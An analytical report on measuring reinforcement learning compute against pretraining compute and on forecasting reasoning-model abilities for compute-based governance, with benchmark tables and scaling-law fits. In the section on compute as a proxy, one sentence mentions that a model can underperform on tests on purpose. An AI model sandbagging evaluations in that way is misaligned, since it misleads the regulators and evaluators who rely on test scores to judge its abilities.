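| Composer 2 | March 2026 | all of Cursor's own training | share of compute | about 3 | Robinson, quoted by Digital Applied |
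| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | all of Cursor's own training | share of compute | about 5.7 | Cursor |

### Why the ratios are not comparable

In the ratio column, RL rises from a fraction of a percent of pretraining to several times its size in about a year. RL grew a great deal, but part of that rise comes from changes in the unit, the scope and the base model.

The ratio of RL to pretraining compute depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours or operations, because chips run further below their peak in RL than in pretraining. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, allowed for this when converting operations into dollars for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They assumed that pretraining reaches 15% to 35% of peak. For RL they give 5% to 20% in the body of the article and 1% to 10% in the appendix, which shows how uncertain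 the figure is. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, a developer that spent equal chip-hours on both stages would do about 44% as many operations in RL as in pretraining with the body's range, and about 14% with the appendix's. Converting from chip-hours to operations shrinks R1-Zero's ratio by even more.

Token counts can roughly indicate which unit a developer had in mind. RL takes about 8N operations per token and pretraining 6N, so RL matches pretraining in operations once the model has written three-quarters as many tokens as it read in pretraining. Kimi K2.5 builds on Kimi K2, which Moonshot pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND rule the base took at least 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Cursor's own training for Composer 2 took three times as many operations, all of them RL, the model would have written about 35 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times as many as R1-Zero.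 If Robinson was instead counting chip-hours, and RL ran at a tenth of pretraining's speed, the model would have written about 3.5 trillion. Some of the compute went to continued pretraining, so both numbers should be lower. Cursor has not said which unit it used, but chip-hours or dollars seem more likely than operations.

The ratios also cover different kinds of compute. Epoch AI reads OpenAI's axis as RL only, Kourabi and Patel estimate all post-training, and Cursor's later shares include more next-token prediction, which any other developer would count as pretraining. None of the ratios clearly includes experiments. This could matter a lot, since Epoch AI thinks developers may need many parallel trials to find out which problems and graders work, and that these trials could use far more compute than the main run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of released models took 9.6%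 of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. They count pretraining and post-training together as the final run, so their shares don't show how any of the three companies divided compute between the two.

The ratio also depends on the compute used to pretrain the base model, which may come from another company. Cursor's ratio is high partly because its base model took relatively little compute. If the base took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Cursor's shares refer to operations, Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 came to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be only 17% of pretraining for a 10²⁶ FLOP base. Nvidia's ratio is tiny because Nvidia started from a model on which Meta had spent 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company in Cursor's position also has to estimate pretraining compute from what the other developer has published and decide whether to include the earlier model's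 own post-training.

Efficiency gains probably also complicate comparisons across years. Epoch AI has argued that RL has likely become substantially more compute-efficient since o1 and o3, so a developer could keep its ratio of RL to pretraining compute steady and still do considerably more useful RL.

### Epoch AI's forecast that RL would catch up

In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast how long RL compute could keep growing as fast as it had from o1 to o3, when it rose tenfold in four months. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in total, and that figure was growing about fourfold a year. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would reach the scale of those runs, perhaps within a year. It would then make up most of the total, so it could grow no faster than the total did, and progress in reasoning models might also slow.

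The last step is arithmetic and holds whatever the dates are. The timing depends on where RL started, and Epoch AI assumed the frontier was near its figure for DeepSeek-R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If RL and total compute grow from there at the rates above, RL catches up in 8 to 15 months, between January and August 2026. Starting from the corrected R1 figure of 10²² FLOP, it takes 14 to 27 months, which could mean as late as August 2027. If o3 had already used ten times the corrected figure, it takes 11 to 20 months. Epoch AI's "within a year" fits its starting figure if RL grew at the faster end of the range, but it is at least two months too early for the corrected one.

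The evidence since then is mixed. If xAI was counting operations, its RL caught up with pretraining in July 2025, two months after the forecast and far ahead of schedule. If it was counting chip-hours, RL probably still used less than half as many operations as pretraining. By Epoch AI's own later estimate, OpenAI could not yet scale post-training to GPT-4.5's level in August 2025, so it had not caught up. Google had not caught up by January 2026, if Kourabi and Patel are right. Cursor's RL may well have overtaken the pretraining of its base model, but the forecast was about the largest training runs anywhere. Composer 2.5 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in all, a fifth of the frontier a year earlier, on the generous assumption that Cursor's compute shares refer to operations.

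By May 2026, the case that RL compute had reached the overall frontier depended on two words in xAI's post. These figures are not enough to test the later slowdown to fourfold growth. A test would require RL compute figures, in the same unit, for two successive frontier models that one developer trained after RL had caught up.

Cursor has turned back towards pretraining. In May 2026 it said that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times more total compute. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, and according to Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, Grok 4.5, released in July, is the first model the two built together. A developer that pretrains its own large base model will report a lower ratio of RL to pretraining compute than Composer 2.5's unless its RL compute grows as fast as its pretraining compute, even if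 it does far more RL than before.

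## Why does pretraining compute alone misjudge a reasoning model?

A forecast of a model's abilities based only on pretraining compute is the same for every model built on the same base. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base once and built three models from it, the chat model V3 and the reasoning models R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek's test results show how far wrong a shared forecast can be.

### Scores from a single base

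The cleanest comparison is between V3-Base and R1-Zero, because only RL separates them, whereas V3 had SFT and some RL of its own. RL raised the share of problems from the 2024 AIME competition that the model solved on a single attempt from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that the same finished model scores 86.7% when it makes sixteen attempts at each problem and submits its most common answer, a gain of about nine points that required no additional training compute.

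Part of the rise in R1-Zero's score during RL came from longer answers. The score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length limit late in the run, so the gain reflects both better reasoning and more room to reason, and pretraining compute captures neither.

The gap is much smaller in software engineering, where DeepSeek did little RL and says R1 was not a huge improvement over V3. A forecast based on pretraining compute would therefore be roughly right about these two models in software engineering but badly wrong in competition mathematics.

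DeepSeek also tested three intermediate versions of R1. Dev1 is the model after SFT on a few thousand examples, Dev2 has had the first round of RL as well, and Dev3 has had SFT on the 800,000 examples. The final round of RL produced R1. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 88.8 | 89.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
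| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
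| IF-Eval (following exact instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| ArenaHard (how often a judge prefers the answer) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The five models score within 2.4 points of each other on MMLU, so one forecast would work for all of them, although scores this close to the maximum leave little room for differences. On Aider-Polyglot, their scores range from 6.7% to 53.3%. Pretraining compute still seems to be a fair predictor of broad knowledge but a poor predictor of the skills a developer works on afterwards.

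If Dev1's few thousand training examples were about as long as the later ones, its SFT took a few millionths as many operations as pretraining. It still solved 59% of the AIME problems because it learned from rewritten versions of R1-Zero's answers.

Pretraining compute doesn't show what a released model can do, because the figure is the same however much of the base model's potential the developer has brought out. One could argue that RL only brings out what the base already has, so pretraining compute predicts what a model could do after good RL, and 15.6% mostly reflects how badly a base model takes tests. This may be partly right, and DeepSeek more or less agrees. It concludes that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and notes that V3-Base had seen a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

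### Adding RL to the total

The obvious repair is to add RL compute to pretraining compute and forecast from the sum. Forecasters usually plot performance against the logarithm of compute, because each tenfold increase tends to bring a similar improvement. If P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute, including RL moves a model along that axis by

$$\log_{10}(P+R) - \log_{10}P = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{R}{P}\right)$$

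R1-Zero's ratio of RL to pretraining compute depends on the counting method, but the shift is tiny under every method. The last column converts the shift into time, using Erben and colleagues' estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024.

| Estimate of R1-Zero's RL | Share of pretraining | Shift in orders of magnitude | Equivalent industry growth |
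|---|---|---|---|
| Count of rollouts (upper figure) | 0.4% | 0.002 | about a day |
| Chip-hours | 3.8% | 0.016 | about nine days |
| Erdil's first estimate | 20% | 0.079 | about six weeks |

Even Erdil's figure, which was far too high, is too small to explain the gain. If a shift of 0.079 orders of magnitude raised the AIME score by 62 points, then a tenfold increase in compute would add almost 800 points on a test scored out of 100. A third more compute would take a model from no right answers to all of them, and at the industry's rate of growth, that increase would take ten weeks. Using the rollout count instead, the implied gain per tenfold increase is more than forty times larger.

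The shift is also smaller than the error in measuring the total. Erben and colleagues compared token-based and hardware-based estimates for 23 training runs and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, or about 0.15 orders of magnitude. An outsider whose estimate of R1-Zero's total compute could be off by that much cannot tell whether it includes the RL.

Erben and colleagues based a proposed reporting rule on this kind of measurement error. Under the rule, developers need not track in detail any techniques that together take less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks. This is reasonable for estimating total training compute, but it would have let DeepSeek leave out all of the RL behind R1-Zero's reasoning.

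They acknowledge this difficulty with Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. One stage of its post-training used direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They estimate that this stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. The model's average test score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but they warn that methods that use so little compute can greatly improve particular abilities, including ones that matter for risk.

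If Epoch AI is right that the horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3 shows only RL compute, plotting total compute instead would compress the chart in the same way. If o3's RL took a tenth as much compute as its pretraining, the whole chart would span 0.04 orders of magnitude, and the scores would appear to climb almost vertically with no visible cause.

A forecaster can't correct the total by giving RL operations more weight. Suppose that ten times the pretraining compute would have raised V3-Base's AIME score as much as RL did, though nobody has run that experiment. Since RL used 0.4% as much compute as pretraining, each RL operation would have to count for about 2,250 pretraining operations. For a later model that used equal compute for RL and pretraining, the same weight would give a total more than 2,000 times its actual pretraining compute, which is absurd. The weight would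 also have to vary by subject, because RL improved DeepSeek's mathematics far more than its software engineering. And to apply any weight, a forecaster would need to know how much of the total was RL, so the developer would still have to report the two figures separately.

### When RL is the larger part

Once RL compute is as large as pretraining compute, the sum of the two starts to overestimate the model's capabilities, whereas pretraining compute alone underestimates them. A curve fitted to pretraining runs treats each RL operation as if it improved the model as much as a pretraining operation. Some RL operations improve it much less, and those spent on questions the model always gets right don't improve it at all.

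DeepSeek's post-training for R1, including R1-Zero and the preparation of SFT data, took about 45% more chip-hours than R1-Zero alone. R1 beat R1-Zero by 1.9 points on AIME, less than one problem in a year's competition, but scored 4.3 points lower on GPQA Diamond and 9.3 points lower on CNMO 2024, a Chinese high-school mathematics competition. A forecaster who looked only at the larger total would have expected better reasoning scores across the board.

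The extra hours of RL improved the model in ways that a compute total doesn't show. R1 follows instructions much better than R1-Zero, judges prefer its answers, and it is easier to read. DeepSeek made it more readable partly by rewarding it for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance. DeepSeek calls the last round's gains in mathematics and code marginal, although R1's rating on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, rose from 1,746 to 2,029 in that round.

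The effect could be much larger for Cursor's Composer 2.5. If Cursor's own training made up 85% of the model's compute, the total is nearly seven times the base model's, a difference of 0.82 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who put that total into a curve fitted to pretraining would predict the gains of nearly seven times as much pretraining in every subject. Cursor trained the model to write software, so it may well have improved that much or more at coding, but there is little reason to expect similar gains in history or medicine.

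Two models could each take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total but divide it differently between pretraining and RL. Suppose the first used 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 10²⁴ for RL, while the second used 3 × 10²⁴ for pretraining and 1.7 × 10²⁵ for RL. The first would have had over six times as much pretraining, and the second seventeen times as much RL. The first would probably know more and the second would probably be better at tasks its developer could grade, but a forecast based only on total compute would be the same for both.

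### OpenAI's base models

OpenAI may be a larger case of the pattern in the DeepSeek comparison, though the evidence comes from outside the company. Kourabi and Patel trace o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series to a single base model and attribute 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training and RL alone. If they are right, a forecast based on pretraining compute would have predicted no improvement across those releases. They write that OpenAI had pretraining problems in that period and has since fixed them, which suggests that it kept the old base partly because it had no better one ready.

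Ranking models by total training compute also puts GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in the wrong order. GPT-5 is the better reasoner, and OpenAI made it its flagship, but Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute in all. With DeepSeek, adding RL to the total at least moved the forecast very slightly in the right direction.

This comparison is weaker evidence about RL than DeepSeek's. Epoch AI's figures are estimates, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 probably had different base models. OpenAI also had several months between the two releases to improve its data and algorithms, which can raise scores without more compute. Epoch AI acknowledges that innovations in data or algorithms may have caused most of the progress in reasoning models. If so, even a precise figure for RL compute would leave much of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 unexplained.

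### The case for compute as a proxy

Pretraining compute still matters. Erben and colleagues argue that extensive pretraining remains a precondition for post-training to work in the most advanced models. Their evidence includes developers still spending most of their compute on pretraining, and experiments with small models, where results have shifted quickly.

Researchers once needed a model of about 34 billion parameters to score 80% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In *TinyGSM* (2023), Liu, Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it on synthetic examples, which added about 2% to the compute used in its original training. A model a tenth the size reached 63%. Erben and colleagues caution that such small models seem less flexible across subjects than large ones. They cite *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language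 Models* (2025), in which Hsiao and Dutta found that reasoning improved markedly on a wider range of tests at around 1.6 billion parameters.

RL needs some correct rollouts to learn from, and V3-Base could already solve about one AIME problem in six. If it had solved almost none, the same RL run would probably have achieved much less. The effects of pretraining and RL compute are therefore closer to multiplicative than additive, which is another reason to report both.

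Erben and colleagues also defend compute as the best proxy for a model's ability available before the model exists. Test scores measure ability more directly, but a developer can get them only after training, and a model can underperform on purpose or because the testers prompted it badly. A proxy accurate to within a factor of a few may be enough for a regulator deciding which ten or twenty models to examine closely, which is easier than predicting what a particular model can do. Their recommendation depends on this distinction, and R1's AIME score doesn't refute it.

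### Cheap RL on an unchanged base

Compute thresholds would fail, according to Erben and colleagues, if developers stopped building larger base models and kept improving the ones they had with post-training that used little compute. Capabilities would then advance substantially while total compute hardly changed, which they write would "invalidate compute-based governance entirely". Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because it would cover a great many ordinary models and still fail to pick out the most capable ones. They saw no signs of this shift.

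They base that reassurance on the growth of training compute since 2018, which shows that the industry as a whole had not stopped making bigger runs. That growth is weak evidence of whether a developer could get a large gain from a small amount of post-training, as DeepSeek had already done. They discuss R1 elsewhere and treat its reasoning as an ability that emerged without a proportional increase in compute. But they rely on Erdil's figure of 20% for its RL share, which they took as a sign that developers might be moving a sizeable share of their compute into post-training. The corrected share for R1-Zero, 0.2% to 0.4%, is much closer to the scenario they feared: an unchanged base, a second stage that used very little compute, and an AIME score five times as high.

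The scenario held for a while, at least on tests with checkable answers. It does not seem to have lasted, because RL apparently began using substantial compute at OpenAI, xAI and Cursor. Cursor used the same base model for Composer 2 and 2.5, as the scenario requires, but its total compute rose with each release. A threshold on total compute can capture this growth, provided the total includes RL.

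Developers are also still pretraining larger base models. Kourabi and Patel credit Anthropic, xAI and especially Google with significant gains from scaling up pretraining, and Cursor itself has turned to pretraining a much larger model from scratch. If cheap post-training of an old base were enough to keep up, these companies would have had little reason to pay for new ones.

Developers who follow the frontier can still build a strong reasoning model with little RL compute of their own. Nvidia and Microsoft trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning-plus on reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, then added RL that used a tiny fraction of the base models' compute. Epoch AI found Llama-Nemotron Ultra's test scores comparable to those of R1 and o1, and concluded that a strong score is weak evidence of how much RL a developer has done. The compute-heavy RL may have happened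 at another company, just as it happened in another model for Dev1. A forecaster with separate, accurate figures for the follower's own pretraining and RL would then still expect too little of the model, unless the developer also disclosed which model generated its training examples.

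## Can the result of a reinforcement learning run be predicted from its compute?

Neither pretraining compute nor a combined total predicts a reasoning model's performance well, so several groups have fitted separate curves for RL since 2025. The curves work best for a developer that has already seen much of a run and wants to predict its final result. Their constants vary with the training method, the tasks and the base model, and an outsider who knows only the RL compute will not have those constants.

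### A curve for one run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to study how RL results change with compute. Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, after a round of SFT. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training, and every 100 steps the model attempted each of them sixteen times. The share of correct answers is the pass rate, and they fitted this curve to it:

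$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

- $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours of RL, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start.
- $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- $C_{mid}$ is the midpoint, the number of GPU-hours at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- $B$ is the exponent, which sets how sharply the pass rate rises around the midpoint.

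The fraction on the right is the share of the total gain, $A - R_0$, that the run has made so far. With an exponent of 2, a run has made half its gain at the midpoint, 80% at twice the midpoint and 90% at three times the midpoint. With an exponent of 1, it has made only 75% at three times the midpoint. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Each fit applies only to one model and one set of training data. Khatri and colleagues usually leave out of the fit the first 1,500 GPU-hours or so, when the pass rate climbs quickly and less stable runs tend to stray from the curve.

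### The 100,000 GPU-hour run

Their longest run trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the results up to 50,000 hours, extended it to 100,000, and found that the later results followed it closely. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, the exponent 1.70 and the midpoint 10,909 GPU-hours. The shares of the total gain at the halfway point and at the end are therefore

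$$\frac{1}{1 + (10{,}909/50{,}000)^{1.70}} \approx 0.93 \qquad \frac{1}{1 + (10{,}909/100{,}000)^{1.70}} \approx 0.98$$

The second 50,000 hours added a little under 5% of the total gain. Khatri and colleagues do not state the starting pass rate, but the total gain can't exceed the ceiling of 0.645, so the second half of the run added about three percentage points at most. They repeated one run three times and put the margin of error on a fitted ceiling at two points. The forecast was right, but assuming the pass rate would stay where it was at 50,000 hours would have been nearly right too.

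The shorter tests have the same limitation. For the standard version of their method, they fitted the first 8,000 hours and forecast up to 16,000, a range over which the fitted curve rises from 90% to 97% of the total gain. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 17 billion active parameters, they fitted 16,000 hours and forecast up to 45,000, or from 90% to 98%. In all three cases, the fit already included more than three times the midpoint compute, so the curve had visibly begun to level off. This is good evidence that a developer can predict a run's result once it starts to level off, but much weaker evidence for a forecast made while the curve is still steep.

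The choice of curve still made a large difference. Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which for a pass rate would be $A - D/C^B$ with $D$ a constant. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the same results from 1,500 to 50,000 hours and got a ceiling $A$ of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. When they started the fit at 5,000 hours, the ceiling dropped to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 both times.

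The run used fewer floating-point operations than one would expect from its GPU-hours. If the batch of 2,048 counts rollouts, as in the smaller runs, the model generated about 15 million rollouts of at most about 14,000 tokens each. By the 8ND rule, that is at most 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. R1-Zero's RL was about the same size in both GPU-hours and FLOP, so this run reached the scale of a leading RL run from January 2025. The largest RL runs of 2026 are probably far larger.

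### Different recipes, different ceilings

A recipe is a developer's choices about how to run RL, such as the update rule, the batch size, the length limit and the precision of the arithmetic. Khatri and colleagues tested these choices one at a time and found that some change the ceiling, so extra compute can't make up for choosing those poorly.

One such choice was numerical precision. The software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

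The update rule also affected the ceiling. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps GRPO's cap on credit, so a token from a correct rollout stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen past the limit. Under CISPO, a newer rule, the token still contributes, but with a capped weight. CISPO reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO in the early tests, and changing DAPO's limit first raised its ceiling and then lowered it.

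Some recipes broke down before their performance levelled off. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more rollouts hit the length limit. A curve fitted to its first 4,000 GPU-hours would not have shown this. In the standard runs, performance usually got worse and did not recover once 10% to 15% of rollouts were being cut off.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL, which had a higher ceiling than the recipes they modelled on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax and Mistral. When they reversed the choices one at a time, the ceiling barely changed and most of the difference was in speed. The effect of a choice on the ceiling therefore depends on the other choices, so it is hard to predict the ceiling from a list of settings.

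The table gives the fitted constants for five versions of ScaleRL. The last column gives the share of its own total gain that each version would have made after 10,000 GPU-hours, according to the formula.

| Run | Ceiling | Exponent | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Share of gain at 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 93% |
| Longer rollouts (32,000 tokens) | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 44% |
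| Larger batch (2,048 rollouts) | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 46% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 80% |
| Code problems, in a run on mathematics and code | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 | 88% |

The runs with longer rollouts and larger batches start slowly and end higher. By these constants, the larger batch overtakes the standard one between about 38,000 and 57,000 GPU-hours, if the starting pass rate was between 0 and 0.3. A developer comparing the two at 10,000 GPU-hours would have picked the batch size that does worse in a long run.

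Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all follow power laws in training compute. If that carries over to language models, a developer with a larger compute budget should change these settings, and a curve fitted to runs with the old ones would no longer apply.

### A power law across model sizes

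Khatri and colleagues' method requires a new fit for every model. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a large model's results from those of smaller ones. They used GRPO to train 63 models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, and tested each model on 500 problems held out from training. Their main set was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

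They measure a model by the share of problems it gets wrong, which they call its test loss. Despite the name, this is unrelated to the loss in pretraining. Writing $L$ for this failure rate, $N$ for model size and $X$ for either the compute or the amount of training data, their law is

$$\log L = -k(N)\log X + E(N) \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

The slope $k(N)$ is how fast failures fall as compute or data grows, and $E(N)$ sets the level for each model size. The slope increases with model size but levels off at $K_{max}$, and a model with $N_0$ parameters has half the maximum slope.

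For the main test, Tan and colleagues fitted the constants on the base models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used them to predict the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. With compute as $X$, the fit gave $K_{max} = 0.152$ and $N_0 = 17.4$ billion, so

$$k(72) = \frac{0.152}{1 + 17.4/72} \approx 0.122$$

This prediction reportedly agrees closely with the large model's actual results. A second fit, made from the early steps of each model's own run, gives 0.114.

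A slope of 0.122 means that ten times the compute multiplies the failure rate by $10^{-0.122}$, or about 0.75. A model that fails 40% of the problems would fail 30% after ten times as much RL compute. Halving the failure rate would take nearly 300 times the compute. For the smallest model, the formula gives a slope of 0.004, so ten times the compute would remove only about 1% of its failures.

The test checks a prediction of the slope, not of the score. Tan and colleagues give no formula for $E(N)$, so a forecaster still has to observe the large model to find where its line starts. A developer can do this in the first few steps of a run, using little compute, but someone who knows only the model's size and its RL compute cannot predict the score.

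Errors in the compute count have little effect on the law's predictions. Tan and colleagues count 6N operations for each token, which leaves out the 2N for generating it. Adding those would multiply every total by 4/3, which would change $E(N)$ but not the slope. With a slope of 0.122, even a twofold error in RL compute changes the predicted failure rate by about 8%, or roughly three percentage points for a model that fails 40% of the time.

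Tan and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3 family, in four sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The same formula fitted very well with different constants, and they conclude that its form doesn't depend on the architecture. Both comparisons here use instruct models, which have already had some post-training. In the fits meant for predicting across sizes, the slope is about 0.066 for Llama at 70 billion parameters and 0.103 for Qwen at 72 billion, so ten times the compute would remove 14% of Llama's failures and 21% of Qwen's.

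### How a straight line and an S-curve can both fit

Khatri and colleagues rejected a power law, while Tan and colleagues found that one fitted almost perfectly, but the two groups use the term differently. Under Tan's law, enough compute would eventually bring the failure rate close to zero, whereas Khatri's 8-billion-parameter model levelled off with about 35% of its answers wrong.

The most likely explanation is that Tan's runs covered mostly the steep part of the curve, which looks straight over a limited range. Tan and colleagues describe their data as coming from a "rapid performance ascent". In an appendix, they also fit an S-shaped curve, in which some failures remain however much data the model trains on. That curve also forecast the 72-billion-parameter model's performance well, but only after they had set two of the curve's constants from that model's own results.

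In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) derive a straight-line relationship from Khatri's curve by approximating the part that has not yet levelled off. On this line, the pass rate rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute. They use the line because most of their runs were too short to show a ceiling. This limits any forecast made early in a run, because the results might fit the line well without showing how high the curve will go.

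### Varying pretraining and RL together

All of these fits start from a finished base model. To find out how pretraining affects the result of RL, researchers have to pretrain many models themselves, which they can afford only with small ones.

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, trained more than 100 models with 1 or 4 billion parameters from scratch. They varied how much general web text each model was trained on, how much mathematical text followed, and how much SFT and RL came after that. The table shows accuracy on mathematics tests for five of the models, all trained with the same mathematical text, SFT and RL.

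| Model | General pretraining tokens | After SFT | After SFT and RL | Gain from RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 80 billion | 12.1% | 18.0% | 5.9 points |
| 1 billion parameters | 160 billion | 12.8% | 17.5% | 4.7 points |
| 1 billion parameters | 320 billion | 14.1% | 20.1% | 6.0 points |
| 4 billion parameters | 80 billion | 11.3% | 15.7% | 4.4 points |
| 4 billion parameters | 160 billion | 22.0% | 27.8% | 5.8 points |

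The same RL added four to six points to every model, while the final scores ranged from 15.7% to 27.8%. Most of that range existed before RL. The larger model did worse than the smaller one after 80 billion tokens of general text and far better after 160 billion. Four times as much text did little to improve the smaller model. Qi and colleagues found that more general text stopped helping at around 80 to 160 tokens per parameter, and on some tests outside mathematics it made the finished model worse.

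The type of text mattered more than the amount. Without the extra mathematical text, the model sometimes scored lower after RL than after SFT. The gain from RL tended to grow as the model was trained on more mathematical text, but too much SFT reduced it.

When Qi and colleagues varied the amount of RL, returns diminished much as a saturating curve would predict. With 100,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 8 to 16 passes over the data and then stayed level. Adding more problems helped up to 150,000 or 200,000. But at 350,000 and 400,000, accuracy fell drastically because the models had learned to write answers too long for them to finish, and a curve with a fixed ceiling can't account for that drop.

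Shen and colleagues went further and fitted a single formula to both stages, using chess. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then ran RL on puzzles with known solutions. After 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they arrived at

$$R = f(\text{pretraining loss}) + g(\text{model size, pretraining tokens}) \times \log_{10}\frac{C_{RL}}{C_{ref}}$$

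Here $R$ is the share of puzzles a model solves on one attempt, $C_{RL}$ is its RL compute in FLOP, and $C_{ref}$ is a reference level of 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term is the score at the reference level, and pretraining loss predicts it very well. At the highest level of RL compute, the rank correlation between score and pretraining loss was 0.99. The second term is the gain for each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grew with the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84) and more weakly with model size.

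In this setting at least, a forecaster could work out the constants for RL from facts about pretraining. The result also supports reporting the two stages separately, because RL compute and pretraining compute enter the formula in different places. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Extrapolating from the fitted formula gave a best share of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for a 680-million-parameter one.

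Shen and colleagues tested whether the pattern held outside chess by pretraining a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web pages. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. In EvoLM, by contrast, a model of the same size gained little from general text beyond 80 billion tokens. The mathematical text may explain the difference.

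Both sets of experiments are tiny by commercial standards. Shen and colleagues' chess runs used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, a millionth of the compute in a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. They also used only one recipe for SFT and one for RL, so their formula doesn't account for differences between recipes, which Khatri and colleagues found to matter a lot.

### Later tests of the fits

Other researchers have used Khatri's curve with fair success. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies it to self-play, measuring compute by the number of answers the model generates. Removing the last 30% of the data changed the estimated ceiling by only 1.6%. But the paper concludes that the fits are a useful extra way to compare methods and do not replace long runs.

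*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that the curve fit most of its RL runs, but a few were too unstable for any S-shaped curve. For those, the ceiling is the best score seen within the compute budget or before performance collapsed, which nobody can know in advance.

How well a forecast holds up also depends on the subject matter. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, give a theoretical argument for both the S-shaped curve and the straight line. They found that how reliably fitted curves predicted later training varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test. They also ran RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems with a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse.

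Their explanation is that RL mostly changes how often a model chooses each of the strategies it already has. Across 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before RL and 2.66 after. Favouring a strategy that works on the training problems helps on other tasks where that strategy is valid, and hurts on tasks that need a strategy RL has made rare. If this is right, a forecast for a subject outside the RL training would have to account for the strategies the base model began with, which compute figures don't include.

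Even for a single model on a single test, a forecast has to specify how many attempts the finished model will get, because RL often raises the chance that one attempt succeeds while lowering the chance that at least one of many does. Cheng and colleagues usually saw the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts fall below the base model's. However, on a planning task where the Qwen model rarely succeeded at first, both chances rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. Shen's chess models and the EvoLM models show a similar split between the two measures at sixteen attempts.

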